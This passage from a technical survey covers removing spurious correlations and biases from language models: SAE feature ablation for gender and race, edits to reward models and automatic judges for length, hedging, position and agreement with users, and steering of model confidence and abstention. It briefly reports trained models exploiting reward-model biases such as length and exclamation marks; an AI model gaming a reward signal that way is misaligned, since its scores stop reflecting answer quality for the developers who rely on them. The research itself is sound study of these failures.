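where d is the feature's direction and P is the probe's weight vector. A feature that is equally active for both genders scores zero. The test ablates a fixed number of top-ranked features and does not retrain the classifier. The language model agreed only moderately with human ratings, but this mattered little, since SAEs' scores with and without its filtering had a correlation of 0.81.

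The score is

S = (accuracy after ablation − baseline accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − baseline accuracy),

where the baseline is the biased classifier and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the intended variable. Researchers still use the measure. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that 1 means the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation, and 0 means it recovers none. For SHIFT without retraining, the figures in the table give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. For the 55 neurons, they give 0.44. The score is negative if ablation does more harm than good.

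A high score requires the ablated features to contain nearly all the information about gender and little about profession. This is a stricter test than steering. Strongly amplifying one gender feature may change a model's behaviour even if fifty others also encode gender, but setting that feature to zero leaves the gender information in the other fifty.

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and evaluated them on eight measures, including this one. They used the biographies and Amazon reviews labelled by product category and sentiment, and focused on ablating 20 features. In Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, scored best at the usual levels of sparsity. Most other designs did worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, even when more features were ablated. SAEs that reconstructed activations more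 accurately were not reliably better at removing the correlation. The Matryoshka advantage did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M. Simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the eight measures, and SAE features similarly had no advantage over neurons in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

### Is the task too easy?

The 2025 post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the biographies are too simple a test. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues ablated come from the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the model combines it with its context. These features can therefore respond only to individual tokens, such as "she". Ablating just those ten worked better than ablating the 45 features from later in the model.

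| Features ablated | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| 45 from later in the model | 84% | 58.5% |

Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data also worked. A classifier on layer 1 then reached 93.7% accuracy for profession and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion gave only 86.5%. With another model, a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletion, so a language model is hardly necessary for this task.

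On this task, SHIFT removed the dependence on gender but had no clear advantage over deleting a few words. The post doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and a reply to it distinguishes whether a method works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. If SHIFT succeeded only because it amounts to deleting those words, it should fail wherever deletion fails. Deleting a short list of words wouldn't remove a confident tone, for example, or the languages and hobbies that suggest race in an anonymised résumé.

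Ablating only the 45 later features recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy. This is weak evidence that SHIFT can do more than delete gendered words, since some of those features may only carry forward what the embedding layer detected. The reply's other argument is that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, whereas deleting gendered words requires already knowing about gender's role. The experiment did not test this advantage, because the researchers had built the correlation into the data and knew what to look for.

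### Demographic attributes in models that generate text

Ahsan and Wallace looked for features related to race in two Gemma-2 models, using hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In each model, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to "African American", but also to words about cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. When this feature was amplified, the share of patients classified as at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered that share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 in the 9B model.

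Ablating the feature had a large effect when the models invented patients. When the 2B model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and ablation lowered it to 46%. For uterine fibroids in the 9B model, the share of Black patients fell from 99% to 84% with the instruction and to 73% with ablation.

The effect nearly disappeared in more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models patient notes or medical scenarios that differed only in the stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should receive pain medication. They subtracted the score for "No" from the score for "Yes" and compared the result between the Black and white versions of each case. The racial gap was statistically significant in all five combinations of task and model. Ablating seven race-related features in the 2B model,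 or nine in the 9B model, left the gap unchanged in three of the five combinations. It reduced the gap of 0.51 for fibroids by 0.05, and the gap of 0.18 for high blood pressure in pregnancy by 0.03. Ablating race features in five layers at once did not help. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five combinations and overcorrected in the fifth. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite on résumés, where an internal edit worked and instructions failed.

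Ahsan and Wallace also report that ablation changed the difference between "Yes" and "No" by at most 2.9%. The racial gap is better evidence of failure than this small change, because an edit could remove the effect of race while leaving the average answer almost unchanged. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race is more spread out and more mixed with clinical information in long notes than in a request to invent a patient.

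#### Keeping recognition while removing stereotypes

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether ablation could reduce a model's stereotyping without making it unable to recognise demographic groups. Gemma-2-9B had to assign a race or gender to names, which it should be able to do, and to professions, where any consistent preference reflects a stereotype. They measured bias as how far the model's answers about professions were from an even split between groups.

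One study ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's answer (attribution) and, separately, by their correlation with the demographic label, then ablated the top 100 per layer. Ablating the features ranked highest by attribution for gender in names reduced gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved the recognition of names. The same procedure for race reduced racial bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Although racial bias fell on average, the effect varied by occupation. Bias fell for engineers and cashiers but rose for janitors and carpenters.

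Ablating only the features that ranked highly on both lists, however, could raise racial bias by more than 95%. When the model was asked what education a profession requires, ablating attribution features increased the distance between its answers and US employment statistics by 75.5%, because it answered "Bachelor's" for too many professions. Ablating correlation features reduced that distance by about 31%. Many of the attribution features responded to formal or technical language and had no obvious connection with demographics, so a person following SHIFT might not have marked them as irrelevant.

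#### The same kind of ablation in four sets of SAEs

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) ablated features one at a time, using four sets of SAEs. They selected features that were more active on a stereotyped answer than on the alternative. For a question about who struggles with a phone, for example, the stereotyped answer is "grandfather" and the alternative is "grandson". They then measured bias on a separate test in English, Spanish and Dutch. Negative changes in the table mean less bias.

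| SAEs | Model | Average change in bias score | Results with less bias | Significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.0553 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | −0.0156 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of tests, so only the Llama-Scope result is clearly above chance. Removing Llama-Multi features had almost no average effect on the same language model. The comparison can't identify the cause because the two sets differ in several ways, including training data and sparsity (about 50 features are active at a time in Llama-Scope, compared with nearly 11,000 in Llama-Multi). But it does show that an ablation may fail because of the SAE rather than the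 model.

A correct description of a feature did not predict the effect of ablating it either. Of 139 Llama-Scope features with public descriptions, 123 had descriptions that matched the social category for which the researchers had selected them. Yet ablating Llama-Scope features selected for disability increased bias by 0.280 on average. A feature can counteract a stereotype as well as promote it, so researchers have to measure the effect of removing it. Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across social categories.

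### When the dictionary lacks the variable or splits it

Ablating SAE features can remove a variable only if the SAE's dictionary represents it. Tripathy and Buckmann applied SAEs with about 16,000 features at four layers of Gemma-3-12B, the model in their mortgage study. They ranked the features by how much their values differed between Black and White names after controlling for the applicant's finances. None of the top features had a recognisable connection with race, although amplifying a race vector at one of those layers could reverse the model's decisions. They suggest that race is spread over many features or that the dictionary was too small to include it.

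Another possible explanation is that a race feature would hardly improve the SAE's training loss. The difference between the two groups' activations was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so leaving it out would add about 0.01% of an activation's squared length to the reconstruction error. A variable with no feature of its own can remain in ε, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used, ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in activations. The variable remains if ε is kept, but discarding ε also removes other information.

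A larger dictionary may include the variable but split it across many features. Suppose two groups' mean activations differ by 10 units, spread evenly over 50 features that all point the same way. Ablating 20 of them leaves a difference of 6, which later layers can still use, and a retrained classifier can compensate by giving it more weight. LEACE removes the whole difference in means in one step, but it requires labels for the variable. *SAEBench* suggests that splitting also explains why larger dictionaries usually scored worse.

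Sparsity can also leave gaps in a feature. If "actress" has its own feature, activating a general "female" feature on the same word adds to the training penalty, so the SAE may learn a "female" feature that doesn't activate on "actress". Karvonen and colleagues call this feature absorption, and give the example of a feature for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%. Ablating "female" would then leave gender in place wherever the word "actress" appears, while ablating "actress" would remove the profession along with the gender.

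The available features also depend on chance. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn very different dictionaries, and that about 20% of the features in a standard SAE with 4,000 features never activate. A list of features marked as irrelevant therefore applies to only one dictionary, and a race feature missing from one dictionary may be present in another. To address these problems, they require the direction that detects each feature and the direction that reconstructs it to have an inner product of 1. This nearly eliminated inactive features and made dictionaries more consistent. It also improved spurious correlation removal at every level of sparsity in Pythia-160M, but in Gemma-2-2B only when more than about 110 features were active per token.

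## Removing length, position and tone from reward models and automatic judges

Reward models and automatic judges evaluate answers in place of people. A reward model produces scores that developers use to train another model. An automatic judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Both can respond to an answer's length, position in a list or tone when only its quality should count. Internal edits have reduced several of these biases in reward models with little loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. But such benchmarks can't show whether a model trained on the edited reward model's scores will pick up a different bias.

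### How a bias in scoring spreads

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, r. It usually learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, the probability that answer 1 is better than answer 2 is

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Scores of 3 and 2, for example, give a probability of 73%. If the marked answers in the training data tend to be longer, the model can learn to reward length itself.

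Developers then train a language model to produce answers that score well. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The ideal result gives answer y to prompt x a probability

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the longer one scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the trained model is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to give the longer one.

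Developers can also use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to label pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B with DPO on pairs labelled by either of two reward models. Its answers to test questions became 16% longer with one reward model and 22% longer with the other.

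### Deleting directions for length, tone and position

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Four were near the top of the leaderboard for RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model scores good answers above bad ones in areas such as safety, reasoning and chat. The fifth was a 2023 model based on DeBERTa. For each bias, the researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for two sets of examples, using the activation at the last layer and last token.

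| Bias | One set of examples | The other set |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct maths solutions, rewritten to be much longer | The same solutions before rewriting |
| Uncertainty | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the answer | "The answer is" followed by the same answer |
| Stated confidence | Answers ending in one confidence level (low, medium or high) | Answers ending in another level |
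| Position, multiple choice | Correct answer under one letter | Correct answer under another letter |
| Position, ordinary text | Correct answer first in a list of options | Correct answer last |

They scaled each difference to length 1, giving a direction p, and replaced the activation h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

Setting α = 1 deletes the component along p. For biases with several directions, such as the four letters, the directions were first made perpendicular to one another.

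Editing the last layer avoids two problems that arise in earlier layers. First, most reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of the last activation, r = w·h plus a constant, so no later nonlinear layer can recover the variable. Second, setting the component to zero instead of a midpoint shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers. Apart from the constant, the edited score is w·h − (w·p)(p·h), where p is the unit vector along the removed direction, and its average is exactly the same for the two sets of examples.

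However, the edit can distort other preferences if the two sets of examples differ in more than length. Suppose h holds an answer's length and clarity, and the score is 0.5 × length + clarity. If the longer solutions are also clearer, p might be (0.8, 0.6). The edited score is then −0.3 × length + 0.4 × clarity. The two sets now score the same on average, but only because a new penalty on length cancels the reduced reward for clarity.

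#### Length

Fein and colleagues tested the length edit on school maths problems. The table shows how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of about 180 words. The correct solutions were either short, averaging 171 words, or long, averaging 477.

| Reward model | Short correct solution, before → after | Long correct solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
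| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for longer solutions, not an ability to check maths. The four newer models preferred shorter solutions. Their developers had chosen training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The edit narrowed the gap between short and long solutions in every model, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

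The results on RewardBench 2 are harder to interpret. The edit reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in DeBERTa, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues think the increase shows the edit undoing the overcorrection. But AllenAI-Llama-8B scored longer answers higher on this benchmark even before the edit, so its penalty on length in maths solutions may not extend to other kinds of answer.

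#### Hedging and stated confidence

Reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with the "not entirely sure" phrase, the models scored it above a plainly stated incorrect answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the edit, the phrase's effect ranged from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 3.6.

The edit also made the model's preference for plain over hedged answers depend more on whether it could answer the question. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 98% of the time on questions it got right and 94% on questions it got wrong, averaged over four datasets. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%. The drop to 39% is desirable because hedging suits questions the model can't answer. But on questions the model gets right, a plain correct answer now scores below a hedged one about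 a third of the time.

In a separate experiment, Fein and colleagues added a statement of "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the end of each answer. They measured the rank correlation between the confidence level that scored highest on the correct answer and whether the reward model had picked that answer over the alternatives. A higher correlation means the model rewards stated confidence more appropriately, favoring higher confidence on questions where it had picked the correct answer.

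| Reward model | No edit | Half strength (α = 0.5) | Full strength (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full deletion helped the Qwen-based models and harmed the Llama-based ones, which started with higher correlations. In the Llama-based models, the deleted directions apparently carried useful information about correctness as well as a general preference for confident answers. Anyone using this edit would need labelled answers to choose its strength for each model.

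#### Position

All five models were more accurate when the correct answer was in certain positions. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four letters fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points after the edit. It fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and barely changed in Skywork-Llama-8B (7.6 before, 7.7 after). In ordinary text, the gap between first and last position in Skywork-Llama-8B fell from 24.3 to 19.1 points on maths questions, so most of the bias remained.

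#### Effects on general accuracy

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit. It was 69.3% both after the length edit and after deleting the length, position, uncertainty and confidence directions together. Fein and colleagues' statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, but that is a lenient threshold, because the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. Among the newer models, AllenAI-Llama-8B lost the most, at 1.9 points.

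The researchers also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same question. On maths problems, the length edit reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length within each question from 0.076 to 0.007. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. For open-ended prompts, the researchers refitted the direction to such prompts. The edit then improved the chosen answers for four models but made them worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose new choices won only 46% of comparisons with its old ones after an adjustment for length.

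### Biases that the edit did not remove

Two biases resisted this method. One was a preference for answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is" to questions that the reward models could answer correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred the answer that agreed with it in 24% to 63% of cases.

Deleting a direction for agreement also reduced helpful agreement, where the user is right and the model would otherwise be wrong. On one set of questions, the edit lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of harmful agreement from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also lowered helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. In AllenAI-Llama-8B on maths questions, harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The models seem to represent both kinds of agreement along much the same direction.

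The other was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how much more likely an answer was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the answer's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A developer who trains Qwen2.5-7B with one of these reward models might see inflated scores.

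The evidence that style resists a linear edit is less direct, because it comes mainly from classifiers rather than edited scores. Before any edit, a linear classifier detected style only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. After the researchers deleted one direction, the AUROC fell to about 0.53 in four of the five models, as low as for some of the biases they call simple.

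### Fixing neurons at their median

CIRM, a method by Shinoda and colleagues, edits individual neurons throughout the network. It targets five features of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the question.

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record every neuron's activation at the last token.
2. For each feature, select the k neurons whose activations have the most positive rank correlations with it and the k with the most negative. Choose k separately for each feature by testing combinations on the same 500 examples.
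3. When scoring new answers, fix the selected neurons at their median activations.

The difference between two answers' scores with these neurons fixed estimates the controlled direct effect, the part of the effect that does not pass through these neurons. The estimate can still include an effect of length that passes through other neurons. Shinoda and colleagues also tried fixing the neurons at zero, but medians worked better.

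CIRM edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. Most of the neurons with the strongest correlations were in early layers. The table compares CIRM in FsfairX with two corrections that change only the final score. One subtracts a fixed amount per character, and the other uses regression to estimate the usual score for each length, then subtracts it. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

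| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | Accuracy when the better answer is longer | Longer answer preferred in new training data | Win rate after training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93% | 95.14% | 63.19% | 49.74% | 37.78% |
| Length penalty | 85.12% | 93.45% | 41.11% | 46.88% | 44.03% |
| Length regression | 85.95% | 93.45% | 41.66% | 47.07% | 43.11% |
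| CIRM | 78.02% | 95.25% | 63.35% | 51.19% | 39.49% |

CIRM barely changed accuracy where length is misleading, raising it from 77.93% to 78.02%. All the scores in that column fit a set of 1,210 pairs. If that is the set's size, CIRM got one more pair right and the length regression got 97 more right. On the whole benchmark, the length regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 86.68% to 90.08%, while CIRM raised it to 86.80%.

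The last two columns show larger gains. Shinoda and colleagues had the reward models rank five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt. A GPT-4 model compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. CIRM raised the win rate by 1.5 points and the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, by 1.7 points. With GRM, the gains were 2.7 and 4.4 points. Both length corrections did better than CIRM on the length-controlled win rate with FsfairX, but they lowered the ordinary win rate.

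After the edit, FsfairX preferred longer answers slightly more often, so a weaker length bias can't explain its gains. It also chose answers with more bold text slightly more often. The edit may have improved the rankings in some other way, or the gains may partly reflect variation between training runs. With GRM, the edit reduced how often the model preferred the longer answer, from 54.9% to 51.7%. But when Gemma-2-9B was trained on GRM's rankings, CIRM lowered the ordinary win rate from 57.2% to 56.6%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would help show whether the choice of neurons matters.

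### Steering judges in both directions

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied automatic judges that grade answers from 1 to 10. They added cues to answers without changing the content, such as a note that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful, a claim that GPT-2 wrote it, or emotional wording. Negative cues lowered the average scores of all seven judges. The drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Positive cues had much smaller effects. The researchers also tested six kinds of cue on human raters, who judged the versions equal in quality for all six.

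The researchers found a direction v for each cue by comparing a judge's activations on the original and altered answers, using only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They then steered the judge by changing the activation h at one layer to h + αv. Adding v for an unaltered answer lowered its score as the negative cue would, and subtracting v for an altered answer brought its score back near the original. They limited α so that at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of answers stayed mostly the same.

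Xu and colleagues used two controls to test whether the choice of direction mattered. They report that random directions of the same length shifted the distribution of scores at least ten times less than the correct direction. Directions for a different cue shifted it 2 to 2.5 times less than the correct direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. These ratios imply that the correct direction had about 6 to 11 times the effect of a random one, so "ten times" is approximate. The directions are therefore partly specific to each cue, but they also share something, which could be a general tendency toward lower scores. Deleting this shared component might also affect how the judge grades answers that really are bad.

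Xu and colleagues describe the steering as a test of cause and effect, not a method of removing bias. Steering every answer would raise the scores of unaltered answers too. They also steered along only one of the three to five dimensions that each kind of cue occupies.

The directions could instead help identify unreliable scores. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations' positions along these directions to predict whether a negative cue would lower a judge's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks absent from its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. A more complex classifier using more features did better on familiar benchmarks but reached only 0.75 on the new ones. These figures don't measure how well the biased scores can be corrected.

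### When removing one bias strengthens another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that a correction can pass its tests and still make the trained model worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus a penalty for each token. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

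| Measure after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and agreement with users did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused them to change. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm, but it does not explain exactly how. Shorter answers may sound more confident because they leave out hedges, or the model may be less accurate when it writes less.

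Shinoda and colleagues found a similar case. When they trained Gemma-2-9B on GRM's rankings, adding the length penalty increased the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66, and the length regression increased it to 0.62. With CIRM, the average was 0.49. Neither length correction increased exclamation marks with FsfairX, so the substitution depends on the reward model.

#### Why a benchmark can miss it

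A simplified case from Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality, and the starting model's answers vary in all three according to a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Training shifts the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with all the rewarded features, divided by β. If a correction removes length from the reward, then relative to training without the correction,

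change in confidence = −Σ(length, confidence)/β and change in quality = −Σ(length, quality)/β.

Longer answers from the starting model might tend to be less confident but better. If length has a covariance of −0.5 with confidence and 0.5 with quality, and β is 1, the correction raises confidence by 0.5 and lowers quality by 0.5. The reward for confidence hasn't changed, but confidence rises because the reward for length had been lowering it.

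These covariances are properties of the model being trained, while a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 uses a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four starting models for which the reward, the correction and every possible score on a fixed set of answers are identical. The correction succeeds with the first model, succeeds with the second but shifts another bias, causes a harmful substitution with the third, and only lowers quality with the fourth. Even a benchmark that included the true quality of every answer could not distinguish these outcomes. They also proved that measuring quality and the other features in the trained models' own answers is enough to distinguish them, provided the list of features includes all those that matter.

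None of the 30 published works they reviewed on reducing such biases reported all these measurements. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and agreement with users.

#### What this means for internal edits

The penalty in the training experiment changed the final score, not the activations, but the argument applies to any edit that makes a reward model rely less on one feature. The difference is small at the last layer, where deleting a direction also amounts to subtracting a term from the score. Lamparth and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind *One Bias After Another*, count that paper's edit among those that lowered quality in at least one setting, because of the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

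They also retested the length regression that did so well on Shinoda and colleagues' benchmark. Across all prompts together, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices on maths problems became 3.6 points less accurate. Fein and colleagues' edit left less correlation within prompts, and that correlation matters more when choosing among answers to one question. But choosing the best of 64 answers is a less demanding test than training, and they don't report the confidence of the chosen answers.

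### Asking the judge to correct itself

A judge that writes text can also follow instructions about bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of instruction on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. One warned the judge about a specific bias before it compared two answers, and the other asked it to criticise its first decision for that bias and then decide again.

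In the test for confident tone, the incorrect answer used phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and the correct answer used phrases such as "It is possible that". In the test for authority, the incorrect answer included invented citations. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge and bias | No instruction | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
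| Claude Opus 4.6, confident tone | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, confident tone | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, confident tone | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Across seven biases, self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings improved 13 and made 7 slightly worse, but they worked better than self-criticism against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes on that test without instructions, of which a warning corrected 62 and self-criticism 28. When criticising itself, the judge typically recognised that a citation was invented but still described its decision as unbiased. Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look for "any systematic bias", without naming one, also helped with most of the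 biases, though usually less.

In the tests for tone and authority, the confident answer, or the one with citations, is always wrong, so a judge could get a perfect score just by rejecting every such answer. Fein and colleagues' tests can detect this overcorrection because they compare plain and hedged versions of both correct and incorrect answers.

Yin and colleagues did not compare their instructions with internal edits. Xu and colleagues come closest. They found that steering restored fair scores four to six times as effectively as rewriting the answer to counter the cue, but rewriting an answer is different from warning the judge. Instructions worked for Yin and colleagues but failed in the realistic prompts of Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. This may be because most of Yin and colleagues' questions have answers that the judge can check, while a résumé has no single correct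 decision.

The choice of method often depends on the kind of model. Instructions work with judges run through commercial services that don't expose activations, although having a judge criticise its own decision requires running it again. Most reward models output only a number, so they can't criticise their own decisions, but deleting a direction from their last activation adds almost no computation to scoring.

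## Removing a model's confidence in its own answers

The confident tone that influenced reward models and judges was in the text they were grading. A model also has confidence in its own answers, and this is riskier to remove because a model can abstain when its confidence is low, for example by answering "I don't know". Most experiments steer this confidence up or down. A few remove part of it, but they mainly measure how the model expresses its confidence. There seems to be no published test of whether a model still abstains on the right questions after researchers erase its internal confidence.

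### Three meanings of confidence

Researchers use the word for three quantities. The answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose. It comes from the scores z₁, z₂ and so on for the possible answers. It is often too high, so researchers divide the scores by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities:

p₁ = e^(z₁/τ) / (e^(z₁/τ) + e^(z₂/τ) + …).

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores for the possible answers by a number τ before converting them to probabilities. This number is chosen so that the probabilities match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. If two answers have scores of 4 and 0, for example, the preferred answer has a probability of 98% when τ = 1 and 73% when τ = 4. The ranking of the answers stays the same.

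The reported confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "85" or "highly likely". The internal estimate is the hypothesized part of the activations that affects both measures. The evidence that a single such estimate exists is mixed.

Models also express confidence through their wording without being asked to, but this wording is a poor predictor of correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers, and predicting correctness from the wording gave an AUROC of only 0.56.

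A model's confidence should affect whether it abstains, but it is unwanted when the model checks its earlier answer against a document, because that verdict should depend only on the document. Whether confidence should affect wording is less clear. Phrases such as "definitely" add no evidence and can mislead a reader, but wording that matched the model's uncertainty would be useful. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) aims for such a match. It identifies a single direction that controls how uncertain the wording is, and steers along it to make the wording match how much the model's answers vary in meaning.

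### Steering confidence changes how often a model abstains

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, tested whether models use confidence to decide when to abstain. They studied GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases, with steering only in Gemma:

1. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the answer probability and, using a separate prompt, the reported confidence.
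2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it answered 500 of the questions with the fifth option available.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions. The answer probability from the first phase predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability was about 77%. Abstaining raised accuracy only modestly, from 63.7% on all questions in the first phase to 69.1% on the questions it still answered. In the fourth phase, GPT-4o abstained more often at higher thresholds, but it was more cautious than instructed. When its answer probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at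 a threshold of only 46%.

To build the steering vector, the researchers calculated a margin for each question,

m = (highest probability among the four answers) − (probability of abstaining).

They selected 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly, and subtracted the low group's mean activation from the high group's. They scaled the resulting vector to 3% of the activations' usual length, then added or subtracted up to twice this scaled vector at the last token before the answer.

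Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. Given these rates, Gemma answered about 14% of all questions incorrectly with the low-confidence push and 43% with the high-confidence push.

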